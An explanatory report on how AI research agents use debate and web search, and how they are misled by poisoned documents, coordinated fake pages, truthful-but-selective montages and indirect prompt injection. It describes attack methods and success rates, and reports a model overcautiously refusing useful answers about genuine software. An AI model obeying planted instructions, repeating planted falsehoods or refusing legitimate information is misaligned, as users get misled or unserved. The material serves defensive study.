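Discussion makes individual agents more or less confident, but on average it moves them neither towards the truth nor away from it. Voting still helps. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time before any discussion. The result about discussion assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it listens to, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a competing theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. If an agent brought a new document to the debate, the discussion would presumably also move the agents towards or away from the truth on average.

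SocraticAI was an early system whose agents could check facts but didn't have to. *The Socratic Method for Self-Discovery in Large Language Models* (Yang and Narasimhan, 2023) describes how its three agents, running on GPT-3.5, solved problems by talking them through. "Socrates" and "Theaetetus" analyzed the problem, and "Plato" proofread their analysis. The agents could run Python programs and consult WolframAlpha, a service that answers mathematical and factual questions, and they were instructed to verify calculations with it.

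In one demonstration, a user asked for the sum of a spreadsheet row whose number was the 21st prime. The agents asked the user what kind of sum was wanted and managed to read the file after several failed attempts. But they assumed that the 21st prime was 71, when it is 73, and none of them checked, so they gave the correct total for the wrong row. Unlike a file that won't open, a false belief that all the agents accept produces no error message to prompt an investigation. Yang and Narasimhan noted that the agents did check such facts on other occasions, and warned that dialogue between agents could amplify misinformation.

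### Why quotations help a judge who has not read the source

Evidence the oracle has already seen may still be new to the orchestrator, which usually sees only a summary. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put judges in this position. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw the arguments but never the story. A program compared each quotation in the arguments with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

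| Judges' accuracy (%) | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48 | 60 |
| Single adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Model judges that could read the story themselves scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half the gap.

Verifying quotations stops a debater from inventing them. The debater can still choose passages that mislead, but its opponent has read the same story and can win by quoting what was left out. A judge with a single adviser has to guess what is missing. With one adviser, human judges had failed to draw out the key evidence in 74% of the cases they got wrong. In debates, the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of the judges' errors by choosing quotations poorly.

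Khan and colleagues also found that, compared with the standard debate, model judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and better when debaters could only quote. Eloquence evidently helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Extra rounds did not raise model judges' accuracy.

In these experiments, the story was the final authority on every question, and web research has no equivalent. Khan and colleagues expect practical versions to quote trusted sources, so the problem of choosing sources returns. It is also hard to find a quote showing that something hasn't happened, so an agent that correctly argues that the supplier has not recalled revision B may have no sentence to point to.

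Much of the benefit of debate seems to come from giving the judge missing information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that judges with limited access to a text could find the truth through debates with quoted evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate does not significantly outperform simply asking the judge when the judge already has all the information.

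Debate may help people judge unfamiliar subjects even without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. An orchestrator is a model judge, and results for model judges were mixed, with some becoming less accurate.

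### How much of the gain comes from searching

*Beyond Detection*, by Han, Ma and colleagues, tests ED2D, one of the more elaborate debate systems, on misinformation. Two teams of four agents debate whether a claim is true or false, with opening statements, rebuttals, free debate and closing statements. A panel of judges then scores both sides on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics. During the free debate, the software picks out up to five names or concepts from the claim, searches Wikipedia for them, and labels each passage it finds as supporting, refuting or neutral.

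The researchers collected 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes examined between January and June 2025, after the training cutoff of GPT-4o, the model they used. They also gave the simpler methods a comparable search module, so readers can separate the effect of searching from the effect of debating.

| Accuracy on Snopes claims (%) | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answer | 60.0 | 69.4 |
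| One model, step-by-step reasoning | 66.7 | 68.0 |
| Two-agent debate | 68.5 | 70.7 |
| Five-stage debate (ED2D with retrieval) | 74.1 | 77.9 |

ED2D scored 18 points higher than a single unaided model, but retrieval alone accounts for about half of that gain. A plain two-agent debate with retrieval was barely better than one model with retrieval. Even without retrieval, the five-stage version outperformed the simpler methods in the table that used retrieval, so its structure does appear to help. But it also uses many more model calls, and Han and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among an equal number of separate answers.

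Jeong and colleagues kept the debate the same and changed the debaters' tools. Across four fact-checking tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged 47.0% alone and 51.8% when two copies debated without searching. The average rose to 63.3% when both debaters searched a store of Wikipedia articles and 62.9% when both searched the web. When one searched the Wikipedia store and the other searched the web, it reached 71.0%. Rewriting the queries between rounds added at most 2.5 points on any test, so having different sources mattered more than letting the debate guide the search.

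But search alone was not enough. A single agent with retrieval averaged only 44.0%, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or incomplete documents. Han and colleagues' single model gained a lot from retrieval, so the quality of the search module probably explains part of the difference. An opponent with different documents may also limit the damage from a bad search.

A debate can make a wrong verdict more convincing. Han and colleagues showed readers ED2D's explanations and asked them to judge the claims. When ED2D had endorsed a false claim, its explanation reduced readers' accuracy from 59.6% to 42.0%. A correct explanation from Snopes raised accuracy to 81.2% when shown alone, but only to 68.0% when shown beside ED2D's. A safety engineer reviewing the recall finding might do better to look at the register entry before reading the agents' arguments about it.

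### Combining arguments by formula

Agents can contribute opposing arguments without ever replying to one another. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, had agents retrieve news articles about a possible future event and write arguments for and against it. Each argument receives a score between 0 and 1. The software combines the scores of the supporting arguments as

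*s* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…,

and does the same for the opposing arguments to get *a*. If the claim starts with a score of *v*, its final score is *v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) when *s* is at least as large as *a*, and *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) otherwise.

Suppose the claim that the supplier will recall revision B starts at 0.5. A trade magazine's report of battery fires supports it with a score of 0.8, and the supplier's denial opposes it with a score of 0.4. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. If two agents both cite the magazine and the software counts it twice, the support score *s* rises from 0.8 to 0.96 and the final score rises to 0.78, without any new evidence. Gorur and colleagues avoid this by merging arguments with similar meanings and, in the version that usually worked best, averaging their scores. A single press release could still count twice if the agents drew different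 points from two articles based on it.

Retrieval raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, from 68% to 81% on 388 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On a larger set from Good Judgment Open, the same model's accuracy fell from 79% to 76% with articles from the *New York Times* and to 78% with articles from the *Guardian*. A pair of agents often did better than at least one of its members, but less often better than both. The largest gains came from pairing agents that used different newspapers, which fits what Jeong and colleagues found with different search tools.

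### Judging two separate searches

Wu and Cardie (2025), in *Reasoning Court*, tested something close to the second oracle. Two agents research a question separately, and a judge reads both agents' full histories, including every search and the text it returned. The judge picks the better-supported answer, or writes its own if neither is adequate. With GPT-4o-mini, adding the judge raised accuracy from 36.2% to 42.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia pages, and from 70.0% to 74.0% on FEVER, a fact-checking test. A judge that saw only the final answers scored 37.4% on HotpotQA, which suggests much of the benefit comes from reading the evidence.

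Wu and Cardie also tried having the agents debate before the judge decided. Accuracy fell to 39.8% on HotpotQA and 68.8% on FEVER. They explain that the debaters could not add any evidence to what they had already retrieved, so the debate only introduced noise.

When one agent was right and the other wrong, the judge chose correctly in 80 of 95 cases on FEVER and 48 of 53 on HotpotQA. In one mistaken decision, an agent had looked further and found that the actor Jim Cummings voiced a character in the film *The Road to El Dorado*, but the judge sided with the other agent, which had reported that there was not enough information to say whether he starred in it. In the battery case, a judge could likewise prefer a cautious "no recall found" to the report of an oracle that had located the notice.

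A judge can settle a disagreement between sources only if it sees the conflicting claims. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that draw on a shared memory containing planted false records that contradicted true ones. In one arrangement, the memory returned only the record it ranked highest. In the other, it returned all the conflicting records with details of who wrote them, and three agents debated the answer before a judge. The second arrangement reduced the number of successful planted falsehoods from 22 to 7 out of 122, and raised the score for matching the correct answer from 0.116 to 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1. An oracle that finds two contradictory pages about revision B should therefore report both instead of choosing one.

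Errors are harder to catch when the agents agree. In Wu and Cardie's experiments, both agents gave the same wrong answer 88 times on FEVER and 115 times on HotpotQA, and the judge corrected one of those 203 answers. The agents shared a model and a search tool, so they were likely to make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors. Adding more agents of the same kind did not help on these tests, and with five agents, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 36.6%. For the recall question, a second oracle would be more useful if it ran on a different model and checked the regulator's register directly while the first searched the web.

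## Whether models can tell reliable information from false information

The four views all depend, to different degrees, on how well a language model recognises false information. If the model does this well, a developer can let the oracle read freely and rely on its conclusions. Otherwise, the system needs rules from outside the model, such as a list of approved sources or a limit on how far one page can change the answer. Questioning the oracle does not avoid the problem, because the judge that weighs the evidence is usually a language model too.

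For example, a forged inspection certificate for revision B contains only a statement that the model has to accept or doubt, not a command.

### How often agents meet bad pages

One recent estimate comes from the WebSec Benchmark, which AIR Research Lab published in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* that the lab took recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed faults in open-source software, chose the 850 with the most searching, and wrote plausible searches for each. It sent 4,719 ordinary queries, on topics such as error messages and software packages, to eight search services that supply results to AI agents, then checked more than 282,000 results.

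Every service returned known malicious content at least once. Such content appeared in 534 searches, and the rate for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%. Assuming each query went to all eight services, the overall rate was about 1.4%. At that rate, an agent making 20 unrelated searches would have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one malicious result.

The benchmark counts attacks in search results, so it does not measure how often the results are false. AIR counted six kinds of attack, including prompt injection, pages at addresses that imitate those of real software packages, and abandoned websites that someone had re-registered and filled with malicious content. A page that only gave the wrong date for a recall would presumably not count. AIR also has a commercial interest in the result, because its parent company sells a firewall for AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI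 Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The company has not released the queries or the scanner that classified the pages.

In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues tested seven commercial AI search engines and found that their answers often contained malicious web addresses, even when the question was harmless. The researchers' defence reduced the risk but also removed about 10.7% of the available information.

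A search can fail by missing relevant pages, even if it returns nothing malicious. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI gave six models web search and asked them about the news. The models were worst at finding relevant reports. Even a model that judges sources well cannot compare a forged recall notice with the genuine one if its searches never find the genuine one.

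### Websites written to influence AI answers

Some publishers write pages mainly so that AI systems will find and repeat them. Marketing firms call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Criminals do this too. AIR found a page that was built to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects and that linked to a software collection that had carried malware.

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%. They argued that chatbots cite the network mostly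 when reliable coverage is scarce, and that this reflects a lack of reliable information more than successful manipulation.

The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard started from false claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts pressed the chatbot to repeat them, so its figure is closer to a worst case. If Alyukov and colleagues are right about the gaps, a narrow question is riskier than a popular one. For a very narrow question, such as whether a supplier has recalled one revision of one battery, a few planted pages could make up most of what the oracle finds.

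### When a page contradicts what the model learned

A model can check a page against the facts stored in its parameters. If it learned in training that revision B uses lithium cells, it has reason to doubt a page that describes them as lead-acid. But the same check can make it reject true news. For example, a model that learned revision B passed its safety inspection may doubt an accurate report that the supplier later recalled it.

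When a model's memory conflicts with a web page, which one it should trust depends on the question. A capable model's memory is often more reliable than an unknown website for the birth year of a long-dead scientist, but it is almost useless for an event after the training cutoff, as Stojanovska and colleagues' tests showed. The model therefore has to judge how good the source is and how likely the facts are to have changed.

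Two projects from 2024 measured how earlier models handled such conflicts. ClashEval, by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, tested models on questions about matters such as drug doses and Olympic records, and gave them documents altered to contain a wrong answer. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered figure was wildly implausible and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer, so a small change to an obscure fact was the most likely to mislead them.

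Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions. A page's relevance to the question largely determined whether a model's answer agreed with that page. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to look for, made little difference.

### What makes a false page convincing

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models with a system called SearchGEO. Each model searched the web to answer 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced one to three of the top ten search results with pages that promoted a particular product or service, and counted the attack as successful if the model's final answer recommended it.

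| Successful attacks (%) | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with an instruction | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden text with a false claim | 2.4 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False claim only in the search summary | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 2.3 |
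| Three pages linked by citations | 37.2 | 65.9 | 29.5 | 2.3 |

Models almost never followed hidden instructions, but false evidence often misled them. On Gemini 3 Flash, the same hidden text was eight times as effective when it stated a false claim as when it gave an order. Training models to resist commands evidently does not make them equally good at doubting evidence.

The two most effective attacks used several pages. In the first, three pages of different types, such as an institution's site, a news site and a forum, made the same recommendation without mentioning each other. In the second, a review cited the institution and a forum post cited both. Anyone who traced these citations would find that all the support came from the institution's page.

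Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages to separate the effect of agreement from that of repetition. One page from the first group succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating a single institution's page two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted pages up or down the list of results. So extra copies swayed the model only when they looked like separate sources. The 1/*q* bound on the pages' combined likelihood ratio implies that extra pages should add very little evidence if one party may control them all.

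SearchGEO assumes that the attacker has already placed pages in the search results, so its percentages measure what happens after that point, not how often users are misled. It also tests recommendations of products and services, which may differ from answers to factual questions. None of the six attacks varied the date of a page, although an outdated notice may be the most likely cause of a mistake about a recall.

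Failed attacks could still affect the answer. Among attacks with linked citations that failed to produce a recommendation, 15% moved the answer at least 0.3 towards the attacker's goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were also poor at detecting when attacks had affected their answers. In the consumer technology tests, they gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61 after successful attacks, while a separate model that did not know about the attacks gave them 0.30. Asking an oracle to check its own report may therefore do little to reveal an attack.

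Telling models to scrutinise sources and compare them with others helped somewhat, reducing the share of successful attacks from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. *SafeSearch* (2025) also found that reminders had limited value. In its tests, up to 90.5% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, though that figure covers prompt injection as well as false statements.

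### Doubting everything and believing everything

In the SearchGEO test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 attacks and GPT-5.4-mini resisted all but two. Claude often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched about 1.4 times per request, compared with 2.3 for Claude, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on what it had learned in training.

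That difference matters when a question is about something new. In another test, the two models had to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, recent software for running AI assistants. With genuine search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer in all ten cases. After the researchers added three pages about a skill that did not exist, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it and gave the command to install it in all ten cases.

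Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented skill every time, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with genuine results. In eight of them, it denied that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate. Its caution depended on the stakes. When the researchers changed some of the tasks so that the assistant would only read information, not act on it, Claude stopped denying that the software was legitimate, but it still gave no useful answer in three-quarters of cases.

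Neither model distinguished true information from false here, since GPT-5.4-mini accepted both and Claude rejected both. The test was small, and Claude accepted genuine information about other developer tools, so its excessive doubt may be specific to OpenClaw. GPT-5.4-mini's excessive trust was broader, as it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills across three kinds of software. The stronger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

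A low rate of successful attacks can be misleading unless evaluators also measure how often the model accepts true information. An oracle that answered "no reliable evidence of a recall" to every question would never accept a false recall notice, but it would also reject real ones, so dangerous batteries would stay on sale.

### Poisoned documents and models that reason

Much of the research on poisoned sources started with PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues introduced in 2024. For the attack to work, the search must return a planted document, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. Five planted texts per question, in a database of millions of texts, were enough to make models give that answer about 90% of the time.

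*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reason step by step before answering can spot inconsistencies that earlier models missed. The attack used only one planted document per question, which contained a false argument arranged much like the target model's own reasoning. An attacking model revised the document up to three times after seeing how the target responded.

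The attack's overall success rate is the rate at which the search returns the planted documents multiplied by the rate at which those documents mislead the model. On one set of questions, the search returned 91% of the planted documents, and those misled the reasoning model Qwen3 78% of the time, so the attack succeeded in 0.91 × 0.78 = 71% of cases. On two other sets, it succeeded in 74% and 80% of cases. GLM4.5, another reasoning model, gave the attacker's answer in 52% to 71% of cases.

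Song and colleagues also compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model of similar size:

| Successful attacks (%) | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disregard the other documents | 65 | 32 |
| PoisonedRAG | 58 | 51 |
| AdversarialCoT | 72 | 74 |

The reasoning model was much better at resisting the instruction but no better at resisting a false argument written for it. SearchGEO also found that models resisted commands better than false evidence.

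These results probably overstate the danger to a research agent. The attacker could query the target repeatedly and read its reasoning, while the target received five documents and could not search for more. An agent that could look up the disputed fact elsewhere might recover. But an attacker who cares about one valuable question has reason to practise on it, so a defence that works only against careless forgeries is weak protection.

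### False conclusions from true statements

A source can mislead a model using only true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built Generative Montage, a system that selects true statements and arranges them to suggest an unsupported conclusion. It is named after the film technique in which the order of shots changes how viewers interpret them.

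The material came from Twitter posts about six events in 2014 and 2015, including the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, one agent assembled true material into a story, another split it into short posts and chose their order, and a third checked that every post agreed with the record. No post could state the rumour as fact. Without knowing the rumour, the model under test read the posts and reported what it thought had happened. It then had to say whether the posts supported the rumour.

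Every post is true, but the posts together do not imply the rumour. The attack succeeds if the model accepts the rumour anyway.

One set of posts about Sydney described hostages at the café windows and said that someone had counted 13 people. The model inferred that there were 13 hostages, though the posts didn't establish that all 13 were hostages. In another case, the posts said a police officer was present at the start of an attack and later reported his death. The model inferred that he was the first victim.

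Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B, at 55.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 42.4%. Models were often confident in the reports they wrote before seeing the rumour. Acceptance depended heavily on how the story was constructed. On one event, the full system persuaded the tested model 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent that did all the work from one prompt. Two of the models accepted slightly more rumours when told to reason step by step.

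Neither majority voting nor a separate judge fixed the problem. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the model family. A small model acting as judge, which was given the original posts and all five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. It had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when tested on its own, so a stronger judge might have done better.

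The study is weaker evidence about how models handle false information than its acceptance rates suggest. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so accepting a rumour was not always a factual error. The models also had to answer "true" or "false" and could not say that the posts were inconclusive. Some of the inferences were reasonable. For example, one set of posts reported that a plane had disappeared from radar and gave the time 9:39, and the model accepted that it had disappeared at 9:39. The experiment mainly shows that models treat a plausible connection as if the sources had stated it.

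### Why checking each sentence fails

True statements could also mislead the oracle about the battery. Suppose it reads that a warehouse that stored revision B caught fire, the regulator opened an inquiry into battery fires, and the supplier asked dealers to return unsold stock. Together, these statements suggest a recall. But the fire may have started in the warehouse's wiring, the inquiry may concern another manufacturer, and the supplier may want the stock back because of a misprinted label. A fact-checker that compared each statement with its source would find no errors, even if there were no recall.

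The selection is also misleading in a way that no single statement reveals. Suppose there are five facts, each twice as likely to turn up if there has been a recall. If the oracle came across them independently, they would multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and raise the probability of a recall from 10% to 78%. If someone had picked them from a collection large enough to contain five such facts whether or not there had been a recall, their combined likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the probability would stay near 10%. The facts are the same in both cases, so the oracle would have to consider who chose them and what that person left out.

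Hu and colleagues tested whether a misleading story can be detected from how a model responds to it. They showed six small models each post on its own and measured how much it raised the model's belief in the rumour. They then removed the most influential post from the full set. This changed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the sets, compared with 4.8% when they removed a random post.

However, sound evidence also influences models, so measuring how strongly a post affects a model does not show whether it should. The researchers built artificial worlds in which they knew which conclusions followed, and used the same storytelling system to present evidence that did establish its conclusion. For two of the three models they compared, the posts' effects varied at least as much in these sound stories as in the misleading ones, and for the third they varied about equally. A detector based on this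 variation would have flagged between 81% and 100% of the sound stories.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

Hu and colleagues therefore built Grounded Monitor, which asks whether any post would establish the claim if it were accurate. A model labels each post as direct support, a suggestion, evidence against the claim, or irrelevant. Let *g*, *a* and *u* be the numbers of posts in the first three groups and *n* the total number of posts. The monitor calculates

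*s* = (*g* + *a* − *u*) / ⌈*n*/2⌉,

where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half of *n*, rounded up, and any result below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. It issues a warning if *s* ≥ 0.5 and *g* = 0, meaning that the posts promote the claim strongly but none of them establishes it.

Suppose that of six posts about the battery, four suggest a recall, one points against it and one is irrelevant. Then *s* = (0 + 4 − 1) / 3 = 1, and since *g* = 0, the monitor warns the model. If one of the four had instead quoted a recall notice for revision B, *g* would be 1 and the monitor would not warn the model.

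The monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets and only 4.4% of ordinary, time-ordered posts about the same events. With the warning and an added option to answer "uncertain", the accuracy of four models' decisions rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the posts used real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced the names and generated new posts.

A model that accepted nothing would score 66.4% on this test, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours it should not accept and the other 80 were true claims it should. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the version with invented names, and each scored lower on the version with real names. Much of the improvement with the monitor could therefore come from greater reluctance to accept anything. The experiment also introduced the warning and the "uncertain" option together, so it does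 not show how much each contributed.

The monitor's strictness would hurt some research. It found direct support in only 38.8% of the sets about true claims, partly because it does not combine posts. Like RobustRAG, it therefore misses conclusions that follow only from combining two pages. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check each step of such an argument.

It also treats every post as true, so a forged recall notice would count as direct support and prevent the warning. A practical version for an oracle would label each part of its report as stated by a source or inferred by the oracle, to show the orchestrator which conclusions no source has reported.

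### Whether stronger models do better

Newer and larger models often do better, but not consistently. In the true-fragments study, acceptance fell from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 76.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also fell with size across the three GPT-4.1 models, from 85.5% for the smallest to 65.9% for the largest. In the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance rose with size, from 55.4% for the smallest model to 71.9% for the largest. Perhaps the smallest Qwen model was too weak to notice the connection the story was meant to suggest.

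SearchGEO gives a similarly mixed picture:

| Developer | Smaller or cheaper model | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Larger model | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 20.1 | V4-Pro | 9.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 |

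The larger model did better in every pair, which supports the view that judgement improves with capability. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, so general ability is not the only factor. Developers' training choices probably account for much of the difference. The harness also matters. OpenClaw's standard setup raised the success rate of pages that imitated institutions by 31.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it for the two other models the researchers tried in that setup.

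Neither study included the strongest models available in late 2026. Defenders of free reading can fairly say that the trend favours them and that the true-fragments study mostly tested old or small models. Critics can answer that developers often run the oracle on a cheaper model than the orchestrator, as Anthropic did in its research system, so the results from weaker models may describe the agent that reads the pages.

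### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use facts that no model could have learned. The Synthetic Web Benchmark (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) could be a starting point. It generates thousands of linked articles and records which ones are credible and factually correct. Researchers can then place a false article high in the search results and measure the effect.

The test would need surprising true reports as well as false ones. Let *t* be the share of true claims that the model accepts and *f* the share of false claims it accepts. The likelihood ratio of its acceptance is *t* / *f*. A model that accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones has a ratio of 19, enough to raise the probability of a recall from 10% to 68%. A model that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance provides no evidence. A model that rejects everything accepts no false claims but also no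 true ones, so the test should report both shares.

Some of the test's false claims should come from several pages that secretly share one author, and others from true statements that imply more than they support. Each should have a matching case in which the sources are independent or the conclusion does follow. The model should be able to answer "uncertain", and attackers should have a fixed budget to revise their pages after each failure. Researchers could then run small and large models from several developers with the same number of searches, first on their own and then with outside rules such as an approved list or one vote per page.

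Free reading would be defensible if *f* fell close to zero in stronger models while *t* stayed high and the outside rules no longer improved results. If attackers could still raise *f* by adding a few pages that looked independent, the system would need to check where pages came from, no matter how capable the model was.

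## Whether instructions hidden in retrieved text can be stopped

The 13 models in the SearchGEO tests obeyed hidden instructions in only 0.3% of cases, although false evidence often misled them. Some developers take results like this as a sign that training and filters will make such obedience rare enough to tolerate. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Others, including David C, doubt that a model can ever reliably separate instructions from data when it reads both as one stream of text. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

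### How a web page can give orders

The harness marks where the developer's instructions, the user's question and each tool result begin and end. But the markers are part of the same text, and the model processes all of it with the same parameters. Whether the model follows an instruction on a web page therefore depends on habits it learned in training, which no rule in the software enforces. Training on the instruction hierarchy strengthens the habit of ignoring such instructions, but does not give the model a separate channel for them.

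Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection", and Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" that September. The early attacks were direct, meaning the person typing to the model tried to override the developer's instructions. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the instruction in material that the model will retrieve, and demonstrated it on several systems, including GPT-4. The attacker then needs no access to the system, and can reach the battery manufacturer's oracle just by publishing a page that its searches will find.

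An oracle that obeyed instructions on such a page might leave out the recall, reveal which bicycles contain the battery or pass the instructions on to the writer. In December 2024, the *Guardian* showed that invisible text on a page could make ChatGPT's search tool give a positive assessment despite the page's negative reviews.

### One attempt and many attempts

Developers usually report how often a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

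1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per attempt, the chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker would need 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. This is one reason PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in an earlier Anthropic test as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

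Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for a model released in late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

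The gap arises because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one task in ten and never works on the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task is only about 10%, because nine tasks in ten stay safe however often the attacker tries. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise that chance, since later attempts are better than earlier ones.

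An attacker may also not care who the victim is. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious e-mail to a thousand inboxes. A web page can likewise reach the oracles of many companies, and if those oracles run on the same model, the page will tend to fool all of them or none.

### Success rates in 2026

Gray Swan built a benchmark together with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It collected attacks that people had submitted to public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. Each attack tries to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment. Anthropic published these results in its system card for Claude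 Fable 5.1, the report on a model's tests that a developer releases with it:

| Probability that an attack succeeds (%) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without filters designed for prompt injection, while other developers' models may have had some. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer through its screen. When it called tools, which is closer to what an oracle does, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

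These figures depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported that the model's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison.

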